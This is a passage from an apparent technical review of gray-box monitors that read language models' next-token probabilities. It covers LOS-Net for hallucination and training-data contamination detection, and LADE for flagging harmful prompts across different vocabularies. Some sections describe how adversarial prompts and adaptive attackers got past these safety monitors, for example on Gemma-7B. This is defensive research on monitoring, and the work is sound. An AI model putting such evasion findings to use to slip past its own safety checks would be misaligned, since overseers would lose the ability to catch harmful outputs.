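where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability under the model's distribution at that position. The calculation therefore allows for how predictable the next token was. Both μᵢ and σᵢ are built from sums over the vocabulary, so sorting leaves them unchanged.

By the main theorem, LOS-Net can approximate any gated scoring function of this kind, under mild conditions on κ, *T* and *g*. For every ε > 0, some choice of parameters brings the total difference between LOS-Net's output and *R*, integrated over all possible inputs, below ε. The approximation can still be poor on particular inputs, because a transformer's output is continuous while a gated score jumps when a token crosses the threshold.

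The theorem shows that sorting removes no information that these earlier methods used, since none of them relied on token identity. However, its proof assumes that the transformer receives the whole sorted row, not just the top 1,000 entries, and can be as large as necessary. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the right parameters.

### What sorting each row separately discards

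Renumbering a model's vocabulary reorders every row of *X* in the same way. LOS-Net sorts each row separately, so it also ignores reorderings that differ between rows, which renumbering cannot produce.

The smallest example has two tokens and two positions. Suppose one text gives the matrix [(0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6)] and another gives [(0.6, 0.4), (0.6, 0.4)]. The most likely token changes between positions in the first text but not in the second. Swapping the two tokens turns the matrices into [(0.4, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4)] and [(0.4, 0.6), (0.4, 0.6)], which preserves this difference. But sorting each row separately turns both matrices into [(0.6, 0.4), (0.6, 0.4)].

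The list *p* sometimes distinguishes the two texts. If both consist of token 1 twice, *p* is (0.6, 0.4) for the first and (0.6, 0.6) for the second. But if both texts contain the most probable token at every position, *p* is (0.6, 0.6) for both, every rank is 0, and LOS-Net must give them the same score.

A vocabulary of *V* tokens can be renumbered in *V*! ways, but sorting each of *N* rows separately ignores (*V*!)ᴺ combinations of reorderings. For three tokens and ten positions, that is about 60 million combinations instead of 6. As a result, the monitor can't match the model's alternatives across positions. Suppose an answer mentions the year 1912 three times. If "1915" is the runner-up each time, the model may be uncertain about the date, but if the runner-up is a different word each time, the uncertainty may only be about phrasing. The sorted rows can be identical in both cases. The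 earlier version of the paper lists this loss of alignment as a limitation and leaves a remedy to future work.

The same trick was used earlier in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one's next-token distributions. *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (Boizard et al., 2024) compares the two models' sorted distributions, so the models can have different vocabularies. Sorting removes the information about which token each probability belongs to, so the training also uses the ordinary next-token loss on text, which depends on the correct token. Later methods mostly pair tokens with the same spelling or compare the probabilities that both models give to the same stretch of text.

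### Ignoring only a shared renumbering

A monitor can respect the true symmetry and keep more information. Instead of sorting rows, it can treat each column of *X* as one object, the history of a single token across all positions. The *Deep Sets* construction then applies directly:

*f*(*X*) = ρ( Σ φ(column) )

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Renumbering the tokens only changes the order of the terms. In the two-token example, let φ multiply the two numbers in a column. The first matrix has columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which give 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. The second has columns (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4), which give 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap, and it works for a vocabulary of any size. Most tokens have almost no probability anywhere in a short text, so a practical version could keep only the columns that make some row's top *K*.

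*Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence of how much such a monitor could work out without being told which token is which. The models in the paper must give a sequence the same probability after any consistent substitution of symbols. With letters as tokens, for example, "a big banana" has to be exactly as likely as "e cop cekeke". During training, each symbol had a random vector that stayed the same within a sequence and changed between sequences, so the model could learn only from patterns of repetition.

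Those patterns were informative. With a vocabulary of about 130 characters and 511 characters of context, a lexinvariant model reached a perplexity of 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model of the same design. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain.) Huang and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the model's activations to recover the real letters of text encrypted with a substitution cipher. By the end of the sequence, it identified the cipher key with an average precision of 99.6%.

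They also proved that a lexinvariant model can come close to the true distribution of any language, given enough text. Measure the error at each position as the sum of the absolute differences between the two next-token distributions. With high probability, the average error is at most ε once the text has about

*d* / ε⁴

tokens, times logarithmic factors and a constant, where *d* is the vocabulary size. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as much text. The bound also grows with the vocabulary, and in the experiments convergence was much slower with 32,000 tokens than with 130 characters, because few tokens appear twice in 512 positions.

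A monitor that ignores token numbering may therefore still learn what the tokens mean. In a long conversation, a monitor that is invariant only to shared renumbering could perhaps infer which token is "the" and eventually which is "Sorry". It would have an advantage over a lexinvariant model because it receives a whole distribution at each position, not just one token. A one-token answer has no repetition to learn from, so the error floor from the "Sorry" and "Sure" example remains. LOS-Net sorts each row separately, which removes nearly all of these clues however long the text is. Its published experiments do not include a version with shared renumbering, so it isn't clear how much the lost information would help.

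### Detecting wrong answers on the source model

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested hallucination detection on general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA), questions about the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), and questions about which actor played a given role (Movies). For each dataset and model, the monitor learned from 10,000 labeled examples to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The table gives AUROC in percent for two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

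| Model and dataset | Best simple probability score | Semantic entropy | Learned monitor without full distributions | LOS-Net | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 63.0 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 57.0 | 62.4 | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.0 |
| Mistral, Movies | 66.0 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 67.0 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Llama, IMDB | 73.0 | 75.0 | 88.7 | 90.6 | 81.0 |
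| Llama, Movies | 75.0 | 72.3 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 |

The simple scores are averages, minimums or maximums of the answer's token probabilities or logits. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times, which takes far more computation. The learned monitor in the fourth column is the better of two networks that take only *p* and the ranks as input.

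LOS-Net did better than every other gray-box method in the table, but the largest gaps come mostly from having labels. On film reviews with Mistral, it beat the best simple score by almost 38 points, but a network without the full distributions beat that score by nearly 34. Adding the sorted distributions improved results in all six cases, by 1.5 to 5.9 points, which is a better measure of what sorting contributes. The activation probe, which needs white-box access, did much better than LOS-Net on HotpotQA with Llama and much worse on the film reviews. In the other cases, the two were roughly equal.

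### Working with a short list of probabilities

OpenAI's interface had a 20-token limit when Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked in May 2025, and it had the same limit in March 2026. LOS-Net suits this limit because it cuts off the sorted rows anyway.

For detecting wrong answers, a short list of the highest probabilities seems to be enough. On HotpotQA with Mistral, cutting *K* from 1,000 to 10 lowered the AUROC only from 72.9% to 71.8%, still above all the other gray-box methods. The top ten tokens held 99.5% of the probability on average.

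Detecting contamination is harder, because the model didn't write the suspect passage. The most informative tokens are the unlikely ones, which may well fall outside the top 20, and then the list gives neither their probability nor their rank. An operator would also need an interface that returns probabilities for the input text as well as the answer. In one set of contamination experiments, on short Wikipedia excerpts, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that even 1,000 probabilities per position gave worse results than the full vocabulary, which they used instead. Success with ten probabilities on the other task is therefore little evidence that ten would be enough to detect contamination.

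### Zero-shot transfer on BookMIA

The strongest evidence that LOS-Net transfers comes from BookMIA, a benchmark of 9,870 excerpts from 100 books. Fifty of the books are "members", meaning they were probably in the tested models' training data. The other fifty came out in 2023 or later, too late to be in that data. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used the first 128 words of each excerpt and split the excerpts by book, with 80% of the books for training the monitor and 20% for testing it. This split prevents the monitor from recognizing books it was trained on, but it also means the test covers only about 20 books.

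A separate LOS-Net monitor was trained for each of four open models from 2023: Pythia-6.9B, Pythia-12B, Llama-13B and Llama-30B. On the models they were trained for, the monitors reached AUROCs between 89.4% and 95.6%. Each monitor was then applied, unchanged, to the other three models. In 10 of these 12 pairs, LOS-Net beat every other reference-free method, meaning one that doesn't compare the model's probabilities with those of a second model or with another yardstick, such as how well the text compresses. In 3 of the 12, it also beat the methods that make such a comparison.

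Four of the 12 pairs stay within one family, so at least six of the eight transfers between Llama and Pythia must have succeeded by this standard. The two families have different tokenizers and vocabulary sizes, so sorting worked as intended, at least mechanically. The score ranked texts better than the usual formulas when applied to a new model.

The labels in BookMIA are the same for all four models, and they follow the book's date. A monitor that had learned to tell older books from recent ones would therefore transfer perfectly without detecting any memorization.

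### Can a monitor pass the test without detecting memorization?

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested classifiers that try to detect contamination without consulting any model. Security researchers call contamination detection "membership inference", and the paper calls these classifiers "blind baselines". The one for BookMIA looked only at which words occurred in an excerpt. It reached an AUROC of 91.4%, while the best published method with access to a model had reached 88.0%.

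Some of this came from character names and the habits of particular authors. When Das and colleagues split the data so that no author appeared in both the training set and the test set, the blind classifier's score fell to 80.3%, still far above the 50% it would get on a sound benchmark.

The comparison with LOS-Net is rough because the excerpts and splits were different, but the 80.3% scored by a classifier that used no information from a model makes the transfer result less impressive. On three of the four models, the best competing method without a reference scored only between 76% and 80%, so a transferred LOS-Net could rank first among such methods and still do worse than that classifier.

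LOS-Net's input contains no words, so it can't use the blind classifier's shortcut, but it could use a related one. Older books may have more predictable prose, or recent ones more unfamiliar names, and either would affect the sorted probabilities of any competent language model. The monitor would then detect how hard a text is to predict, and this would carry over from Pythia to Llama because the same texts are hard for both models to predict.

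Some evidence suggests that memorization also contributes. All four models were given the same excerpts, but the plain average log-probability separated the two groups of books with an AUROC of 67.4% on Pythia-6.9B and 89.2% on Llama-30B. If the books differed only in difficulty, we would expect less variation between models. The method that compares each model with a much smaller one from the same family, which partly corrects for difficulty, scored between 84.6% and 94.9%. Neither result is decisive, because a larger model might also improve more on older prose than on recent prose. A better control would be to run LOS-Net on the probabilities of a model that was trained on none of the books. If LOS-Net still separated the two groups, it would be detecting something other than memorization.

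The other benchmark in the LOS-Net paper, WikiMIA, is worse in this respect. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from 2023 or later. Das and colleagues found that a blind classifier caught 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, versus 43.2% for the best earlier method with access to a model. Checking whether a text mentioned a date in 2023 or later was enough to beat that method.

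Later work has mostly confirmed the criticism. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which most membership methods did only slightly better than guessing once the benchmark was unbiased. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied blind baselines to several newer text and image benchmarks and found the same flaw in most of them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) attributes high scores on benchmarks split by date to changes in vocabulary, topic and style over time.

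BookMIA is still useful because its members include books that certain OpenAI models are known to have memorized, and researchers want tests for closed models, whose training data is secret. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), for example, presents a detection method that needs only a model's text and applies it to closed OpenAI models. The need for such tests is a fair reason to report a result on BookMIA, but it doesn't make the result evidence of memorization. Better tests now exist for open models. *CheckMIABench* (2026) provides cleaner splits for two model families and checks them with blind baselines, and *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for the difference between the two groups of texts. LOS-Net's published results include neither the benchmark nor the correction.

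The best evidence that signs of memorization itself can transfer between models comes from a different monitor. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) used models fine-tuned on known texts, so nobody had to guess from dates which texts a model had seen. Its monitor, which reads a sequence of features for each token, trained only on transformers but worked without retraining on three models with other architectures: Mamba-2.8B, RWKV-4-3B and RecurrentGemma-2B. On every text dataset, it scored higher on these models than its average on unfamiliar transformers. This suggests that memorization leaves similar traces in the outputs of quite different models. But fine-tuning usually leaves stronger traces than a passage seen once among trillions of tokens, so the result may not extend to a model's original training data.

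### Why wrong answers transfer less well

Hallucination detection does not have the BookMIA problem, because each model gives its own answers and has its own labels. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that a LOS-Net trained on one model's answers had some success when applied zero-shot to another's, but did not beat the simple probability scores. Part of the BookMIA result may have come from the texts rather than the models, which would help explain the contrast between the two tasks, but wrong answers may also just be harder to recognize.

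Briefly fine-tuning LOS-Net on the target model helped. Three models and three datasets give 18 ways to move a monitor to another model while keeping the dataset fixed. The fine-tuned monitor beat an identical network trained from scratch in 16 of the 18 cases and the best simple probability score in 15. Both counts were the same for moves between datasets on the same model. On film reviews with Mistral, a monitor from Llama beat the best simple score by about 27 points, and monitors from the other two datasets beat it by about 30.

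These counts make the practical benefit look larger than it is. Bar-Shalom and colleagues gave both networks ten passes over the training data, whereas normal training allows 300 or more. The result therefore shows that a pretrained monitor learns faster, but not that it ends up better or needs fewer labels, which are the expensive part. Full training from scratch took between 4 and 18 minutes on a single graphics card for Mistral and Llama, so a developer who has the labels to fine-tune an old monitor usually has time to train a new one.

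### What sorting leaves unaligned

Sorting makes the inputs from two models the same shape, but the same numbers can still mean different things. If LOS-Net scales a token's rank by the size of the vocabulary, rank 320 becomes −0.98 in a vocabulary of 32,000 and −0.995 in one of 128,000. This brings back some of the dependence on vocabulary size that cutting the rows to a fixed length removed. Counting ranks only up to a fixed cap would avoid this. The vocabularies in the hallucination experiments ranged from about 32,000 to 150,000 tokens, so the scaling may have contributed to the weak zero-shot results, but the experiments did not isolate its effect. Tokenizers also cut text into pieces of different lengths, which changes both the number of rows and how predictable each token is.

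Temperature also changes the sorted list. This setting makes a model's choices more or less random by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, the distribution (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes about (0.59, 0.21, 0.21). The tokens stay in the same order, but a monitor trained at one temperature may wrongly treat the flatter distribution as a sign of uncertainty. An operator can avoid this by always recording probabilities at the same temperature. Some models are more confident than others even at the same temperature, which is harder to correct.

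Sorting doesn't correct for differences in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose two models both give their answers a probability of 0.9, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Their sorted distributions can be identical, yet a monitor should report a 10% chance of error for the first model and 30% for the second. Correcting this requires labeled answers from the new model, because the probabilities alone don't contain the missing information, however they are arranged. Even if the monitor's scores keep their order, the old threshold may no longer fit.

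It would help if the sorted distributions of different models at least had a common shape. One recent title seems to promise this. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, compared text from six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted how often each token occurred, ranked the tokens by frequency, and fitted the curve

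frequency = *C* / (rank + *q*)ˢ

The curve fitted well for every model, with an *R*² above 0.94 in 34 of 36 cases.

However, these are frequencies in finished text, not next-token probabilities, and the same frequencies can come from very different probabilities. A model that alternates between "A" and "B" with complete certainty and one that picks between them at random each time both produce about half "A" and half "B", but the sorted next-token distribution is always (1, 0) for the first and (0.5, 0.5) for the second. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also converted all the text to Llama's tokens before counting, so they did not test whether the curve holds under each model's own tokenizer.

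The models were easy to tell apart by the parameter *q*, which ranged from 1.63 to 3.69 between models, with an uncertainty of at most 0.10 for any one model. If sorted next-token distributions also follow a common family of curves with different parameters for each model, a monitor would still need some adjustment whenever the model changes.

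## Matching individual tokens across vocabularies

Translating tokens from one vocabulary to another keeps the information that sorting discards. It requires rules for tokens that have no exact match, and it works only if the same words indicate trouble in different models.

In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a monitor called LADE. It uses the model's probability distribution over the first token of the answer to classify the prompt as harmful or not before the model writes anything. The tests used open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters.

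### Choosing the tokens

LADE needs a list of tokens whose probabilities change when a prompt is harmful. To make the list, Lee and colleagues ran two sets of prompts through a source model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One set had 253 harmful requests from a collection called Hex-Phi. The other was XSTest, a set of 249 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For each token *v*, let *h*(*v*) be its average first-token probability over the harmful prompts and *b*(*v*) its average over the harmless ones. Then

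gap(*v*) = |*h*(*v*) − *b*(*v*)|

If "Sorry" averages 0.30 on harmful prompts and 0.02 on harmless ones, its gap is 0.28. A word that averages 0.05 on both has a gap of zero, however common it is. LADE keeps the 500 tokens with the largest gaps, excluding special tokens and punctuation.

A monitor that uses only the tokens of standard refusal phrases is simpler, but it works well only on some models. Lee and colleagues found that it was 93% accurate on Qwen3-8B, 76% on Mistral-7B and 71% on Qwen2-7B. Most of the errors were false alarms, and on Qwen2-7B it flagged 46% of harmless prompts. Adding LADE's tokens raised accuracy on the three models to about 96%, 92% and 97%. The extra tokens are usually unlikely to start the answer, but their probabilities still shift when a request is harmful.

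### Finding each token's partner

To translate the list, LADE turns each token back into text and runs it through the target model's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, that token is the partner. If the text splits into several pieces, LADE takes the first piece that isn't just white space, because the distribution covers only the next token. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for distillation. When "Hundreds" splits into "Hund" and "reds", it gives the first piece ten times the weight of the second.

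The first piece of a word is less specific than the whole word. If a tokenizer splits "Unfortunately" into "Un" and "fortunately", the probability of "Un" also covers answers that begin with "Under" or "Unlike", unless the monitor computes exact byte-level probabilities. *ACTD* (2026), which uses the same first-piece rule in distillation, reports that the rule adds noise, partly because many rare tokens together carry substantial probability.

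Splitting also makes tokens collide. Suppose the source vocabulary contains both "danger" and "dangerous", while the target tokenizer splits the second into "danger" and "ous". Both source tokens now have the same partner, and the monitor would count its probability twice. LADE keeps the full probability for the source token with the highest harmless average, and scales down the others by

*w*ᵢ = *b*(*v*ᵢ) / (largest *b* among the tokens that share the partner)

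Suppose *b* is 0.004 for "danger" and 0.001 for "dangerous", so their weights are 1 and 0.25, and the list contains only these two words and "Sorry". On some prompt, the target model gives a probability of 0.02 to the token "danger", which both danger words share, and 0.06 to "Sorry". Without the weights, the entries are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, so the danger words make up 40% of the total. With the weights, the entries are 0.02, 0.005 and 0.06, and the share falls to 29%. Counting the shared token once would give 25%.

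Collisions are common, with an average of 97 of the 500 tokens sharing a partner with another token across the 30 pairs of different models. The median weight of the scaled-down tokens was only 0.015, so the correction usually comes close to counting the shared partner once.

*TokSuite* (2025) matches tokens by comparing their bytes, after allowing for the different ways tokenizers mark spaces and the beginnings of words. *TokAlign* (2025) learns from text how tokens are used and pairs those used in similar ways, so paired tokens can have different spellings. LADE's rule needs only the two tokenizers and takes almost no time.

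### What has to run on the new model

Once it has the translated list, LADE turns each prompt *q* into 500 numbers. If *u*ᵢ is the partner of the *i*th token and *P* is the target model's first-token probability, the numbers are

*x*ᵢ(*q*) = *w*ᵢ *P*(*u*ᵢ | *q*) / Σ *w*ⱼ *P*(*u*ⱼ | *q*)

The division makes them add up to 1. LADE then measures how close the prompt is to a stored set of harmful prompts from Hex-Phi:

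*d*(*q*) = ⅕ Σ ‖*x*(*q*) − *x*(*r*)‖

The sum runs over the five nearest stored prompts *r*, and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. LADE flags the prompt if *d*(*q*) is at most a threshold τ. To set τ, it randomly resamples the stored prompts' distances 200 times, finds the 90th percentile of each sample, and takes the median of these percentiles. It stores only harmful prompts because they form a tight cluster, while harmless ones vary widely.

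The stored vectors and the threshold both come from the target model. For each new model, someone has to run the Hex-Phi prompts through it, record the first-token distributions and recompute τ. This is quick and doesn't require labeling the model's answers, but it rebuilds the classifier from prompts already labeled as harmful. LADE therefore falls short of zero-shot transfer, since it carries only a list of tokens and their weights from one model to the next.

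Even that list saves little work. A developer who is already running the harmful prompts could also run the 249 XSTest prompts and choose the tokens directly on the target model. The extra prompts would take less than nine seconds at the 34 milliseconds per prompt that Lee and colleagues measured for LADE. The transfer experiments are more interesting as evidence that the same words separate harmful from harmless prompts in different models.

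### Transfer among six models

Lee and colleagues tested all 36 combinations of source and target model using the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Accuracy averaged 96.6%, and lists from another model worked about as well as lists from the target itself.

The rule for split tokens improved accuracy the most. Average accuracy was 89.3% with neither correction, 94.1% with the collision weights alone, and 96.5% with the rule for split tokens alone. Adding the weights to that rule raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

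Without the corrections, some transfers to Llama-2 fell to about 40%. A plausible reason is that some tokenizers put a separate space marker before a word. If LADE matched words to that marker, much of the list would map to one token and all prompts would look alike. A monitor that flagged every prompt would score 40% if the two harmful and three harmless test sets counted equally.

The 96.6% accuracy is probably somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues chose the 90% setting for the threshold after comparing accuracy on their benchmarks. Settings of 88% and 93% both lowered accuracy to about 94%.

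The average also doesn't show a failure on Gemma-7B, where one kind of adversarial prompt still obtained harmful answers in 41 of 50 cases with LADE running, compared with none on Qwen2-7B. These prompts moved probability onto a target token that several source tokens shared and that the stored harmful prompts rarely activated. This increased their distance from the stored prompts, so LADE let them through. Scaling down duplicates doesn't solve this, because the shared token keeps its full weight.

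### Comparison with guard models

A guard model is a separate language model or classifier trained to recognize harmful text. Lee and colleagues compared three guard models with LADE, using Llama-3-8B as both source and target, so the comparison did not test transfer.

| Monitor | Average accuracy | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LADE | 96.9% | 34 ms |
| WildGuard-7B | 94.7% | 553 ms |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 85.2% | 86 ms |
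| Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 57.5% | 15 ms |

LADE's lead over WildGuard comes from one of the ten test sets, a group of adversarial prompts that another language model had repeatedly rewritten. LADE caught 78% of them and WildGuard 55%. On the other nine sets, LADE averaged 99.0% and WildGuard 99.1%. WildGuard was slightly better at recognizing plain harmful requests.

The advantage in speed is clearer. LADE's 34 milliseconds include the target model's processing of the prompt, which the model has to do anyway to answer.

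LADE also works with limited access to probabilities. When Lee and colleagues kept only the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens and set the rest to zero, the decision changed for one of 6,999 prompts. Most of the 500 tokens are outside the top 20 on any given prompt, but the few inside it seem to be enough.

None of these monitors performed well against an attacker who knew exactly how the monitor worked. In such a test with 50 harmful prompts, LADE caught 24 and WildGuard caught 11.

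### Dependence on safety training

LADE's signal seems to come largely from the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Its accuracy was 68.4% on the base version of Gemma-7B, 94.0% on the version trained to follow instructions, and higher still on two later Gemma models. On the base model, LADE missed all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and wrongly flagged about a third of ordinary instructions.

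Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training. The comparison supports this but can't isolate the effect of safety training, because instruction training also teaches a model to answer in a chat format. A base model may continue a question with another question, so its first token indicates much less about how it would respond to a request.

The signal can exist even when the model doesn't refuse. Without a defense, the instruction-trained Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to 438 of the 520 AdvBench requests, yet LADE flagged 91% of them. In another test, Lee and colleagues chose tokens using only the 19 Hex-Phi prompts that Llama-3-8B had not refused. The new list shared 88% of its tokens with the original and worked equally well. Even weak safety training apparently shifts the probabilities of many possible openings. This is useful because a monitor matters most when the model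 is about to comply.

LADE distinguishes harmful prompts from merely sensitive ones much more reliably on some models than on others. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that LADE flagged in four sets of realistic requests.

| Target model | Near-harmful topics | Security | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
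| Qwen2-7B | 22.0% | 8.8% | 13.7% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.0% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 9.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 10.1% | 12.8% | 6.3% |

Mistral-7B was the weakest target overall. LADE flagged 82 of 500 everyday instructions on it because Mistral's first-token probabilities for them happened to resemble its probabilities for harmful requests. The prompts were not especially ambiguous, since LADE flagged only one of those 82 on Llama-3-8B. LADE also let through 68 of 833 plain harmful requests that Mistral then answered. A medical service could hardly use a monitor that blocks one harmless question in eight. The threshold rule uses only harmful prompts, so a developer would also have to run harmless prompts through each new model to detect this problem.

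### Models that don't start with the answer

LADE reads the first token because the signal is strongest there. On its own, the first position gave 96.6% accuracy, the second 92.2% and the third 84.5%, and combining positions didn't help. This fits the argument in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes a model's probabilities over its first few output tokens.

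Some models begin every answer with the same marker or heading. The marker then has a probability close to 1 regardless of the prompt, so the monitor should skip to the first position where more than one token has a substantial probability.

Models that reason before answering are a harder case. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) give examples in which the reasoning starts with "Okay, so" whether the model later refuses or complies. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested how well the first reasoning token predicts refusal in four open models. The token's text was almost useless, with an AUROC of 50% to 60%, while a probe on the activation at the same token reached 90% to 97%.

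A next-token distribution falls between these two. The model computes it from an activation, so it could contain much of the same information. But if "Okay" has a probability of 0.999, the signal has to lie in how the remaining 0.001 is divided among the other tokens, and a short list of probabilities from an interface may not capture that. LADE did well on Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning first, but Lee and colleagues don't specify which mode they used.

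The monitor could instead wait for the first token after the reasoning. Waiting loses the advantage of deciding early, and the signal may have changed by then. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in poorly aligned reasoning models, internal signs of refusal stayed strong through most of the reasoning and dropped abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer. If a provider hides the reasoning and its probabilities, though, a gray-box monitor can read only the start of the visible answer.

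Developers may also move the signal deliberately. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess each request before a decision token. The changes from this training spread across the assessment and peak near the decision. A monitor for such a model would first have to find the position of that peak.

### Words that split differently in other languages

LADE's benchmarks are in English, where common opening words are often single tokens. In many other languages, tokenizers cut words into smaller pieces. Sreenivas and colleagues note that "περιο", the start of a Greek word, is one token for Llama 3 and five for Qwen3. LADE's rule would match it to the first of those five, which may begin many unrelated words. More tokens would then share the same match, and each would be less informative.

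A model will usually answer a Spanish question in Spanish, but a token list built from English prompts may contain few Spanish openings. Adding harmful and harmless prompts in each language might fix the list, but the underlying signal may also be weaker outside English. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested probes trained on English prompts in other languages and found that they got worse in languages with less training data when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. These probes read activations at the last token of the prompt, where a model also computes its first-token distribution.

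### Token identity against order

The strongest argument for keeping token identity is that confidence can mean opposite things in different models. The "Sorry" and "Sure" example showed this with invented numbers, and *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides a real case. One of the scores it tested was the probability of the most likely first token, treating low confidence as a sign of an adversarial prompt. Renumbering the vocabulary cannot affect this score, yet against one kind of attack its AUROC was 89% on Llama-2-7B, 17% on Vicuna-7B and 5% on Vicuna-13B.

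An AUROC of 5% means the score separates the prompts very well, but in the wrong direction. On Vicuna-13B, the adversarial prompts made the model more confident than the harmless ones did. A monitor trained on Llama 2 to treat low confidence as suspicious would be wrong almost every time, and the confidence score alone wouldn't reveal the reversal. LOS-Net uses much more than one probability, but any monitor that receives only sorted distributions could have the same problem, because it can't distinguish confidence in "Sorry" from confidence in "Sure".

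A monitor that uses only the sorted probabilities, ignoring which tokens they belong to, can still work if someone fits it to each model. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, trained a small classifier on the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five positions. On Llama 2, it caught 99.8% of adversarial prompts and flagged under 1% of harmless ones. On Vicuna-13B, it flagged about 12% of harmless prompts. With LADE on a version of Vicuna-13B, 14 of 1,500 harmless prompts ended in a refusal, whether by LADE or by the model. The two studies used different prompts, so this is only weak evidence that token identity helps. A fair comparison would also rebuild a sorted monitor on each target model from the same Hex-Phi prompts, as LADE does.

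Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, although for distillation rather than monitoring. They trained the same small model to imitate three larger ones. Translating token identities gave average benchmark scores of 39.0%, 41.5% and 38.7%, while matching sorted probabilities gave 25.1%, 34.2% and 32.8%. This gap may not carry over to monitors, because they need only enough information to produce a score, while a model trained to imitate another must produce the right words.

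Keeping token identity makes the monitor depend on habits that models happen to share, though these seem fairly widespread. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studied how three models with different tokenizers respond to questions about things that don't exist. In all three, the tokens most associated with uncertainty included "Unfortunately", "Sorry" and "I". Some of the similarity may arise because developers often train models on the output of other models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the same opening sentences led to broadly similar refusals in two models that had learned from the same larger one.

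LADE can adapt to some changes in these habits because it rebuilds its stored set on each target. If a new model prefers "I'm" to "Sorry", the stored harmful prompts will reflect that, as long as "I'm" is on the list. If the model opens its refusals with words that the source model never used, those words won't be on the list, and the developer will have to choose the tokens again.

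## Handling different ways of splitting text into tokens

LADE reads only one position, but it still needs a rule for split tokens. The problem is harder for a monitor that reads a whole answer, because two tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The table of next-token probabilities has a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary entry. Renumbering the vocabulary reorders the columns, but splitting the text differently changes the rows. If one tokenizer keeps "vinegar" whole and another splits it into "vin" and "egar", the second table has an extra row, so reordering can't make the two tables match.

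The rows also have different meanings. In the first model, a single row covers the choice of a whole word. In the second, one row covers how the word starts, and the next covers how it continues after "vin". Rearranging a trained model's weights can't adapt it to a different way of splitting text, because a model that has only ever read "vinegar" as one token has learned almost nothing about how often "egar" follows "vin".

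### Which statistics survive a different split

A 12-letter word might be one token for model A, with a probability of 0.02, and three tokens for model B, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The three multiply to 0.02, so both models give the word the same probability. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Statistic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −3.91 | −3.91 |
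| Mean per character | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Mean per token | −3.91 | −1.30 |
| Least likely token | −3.91 | −2.30 |

A monitor that flags text when the mean per token falls below −2 would flag this word on model A but not on model B. The mean per character avoids this problem because the number of characters doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The same is true of bytes, and plain English letters take one byte each.

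Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least likely *K*% of a text's tokens, so changing the tokenizer distorts its score in two ways. The hard word contributes −2.30 on model B instead of −3.91, and *K*% of a longer token list includes more tokens.

Entropy per token also changes with the tokenizer. If four words are equally likely, a model that picks whole words has an entropy of 2 bits at that step. If each word is instead split into two tokens, with an even choice between two options at each step, the entropy is 1 bit per step. The total is still 2 bits, but the average per token is halved. In less regular cases, such as when one word is a single token and another is three, the totals match only on average over many texts.

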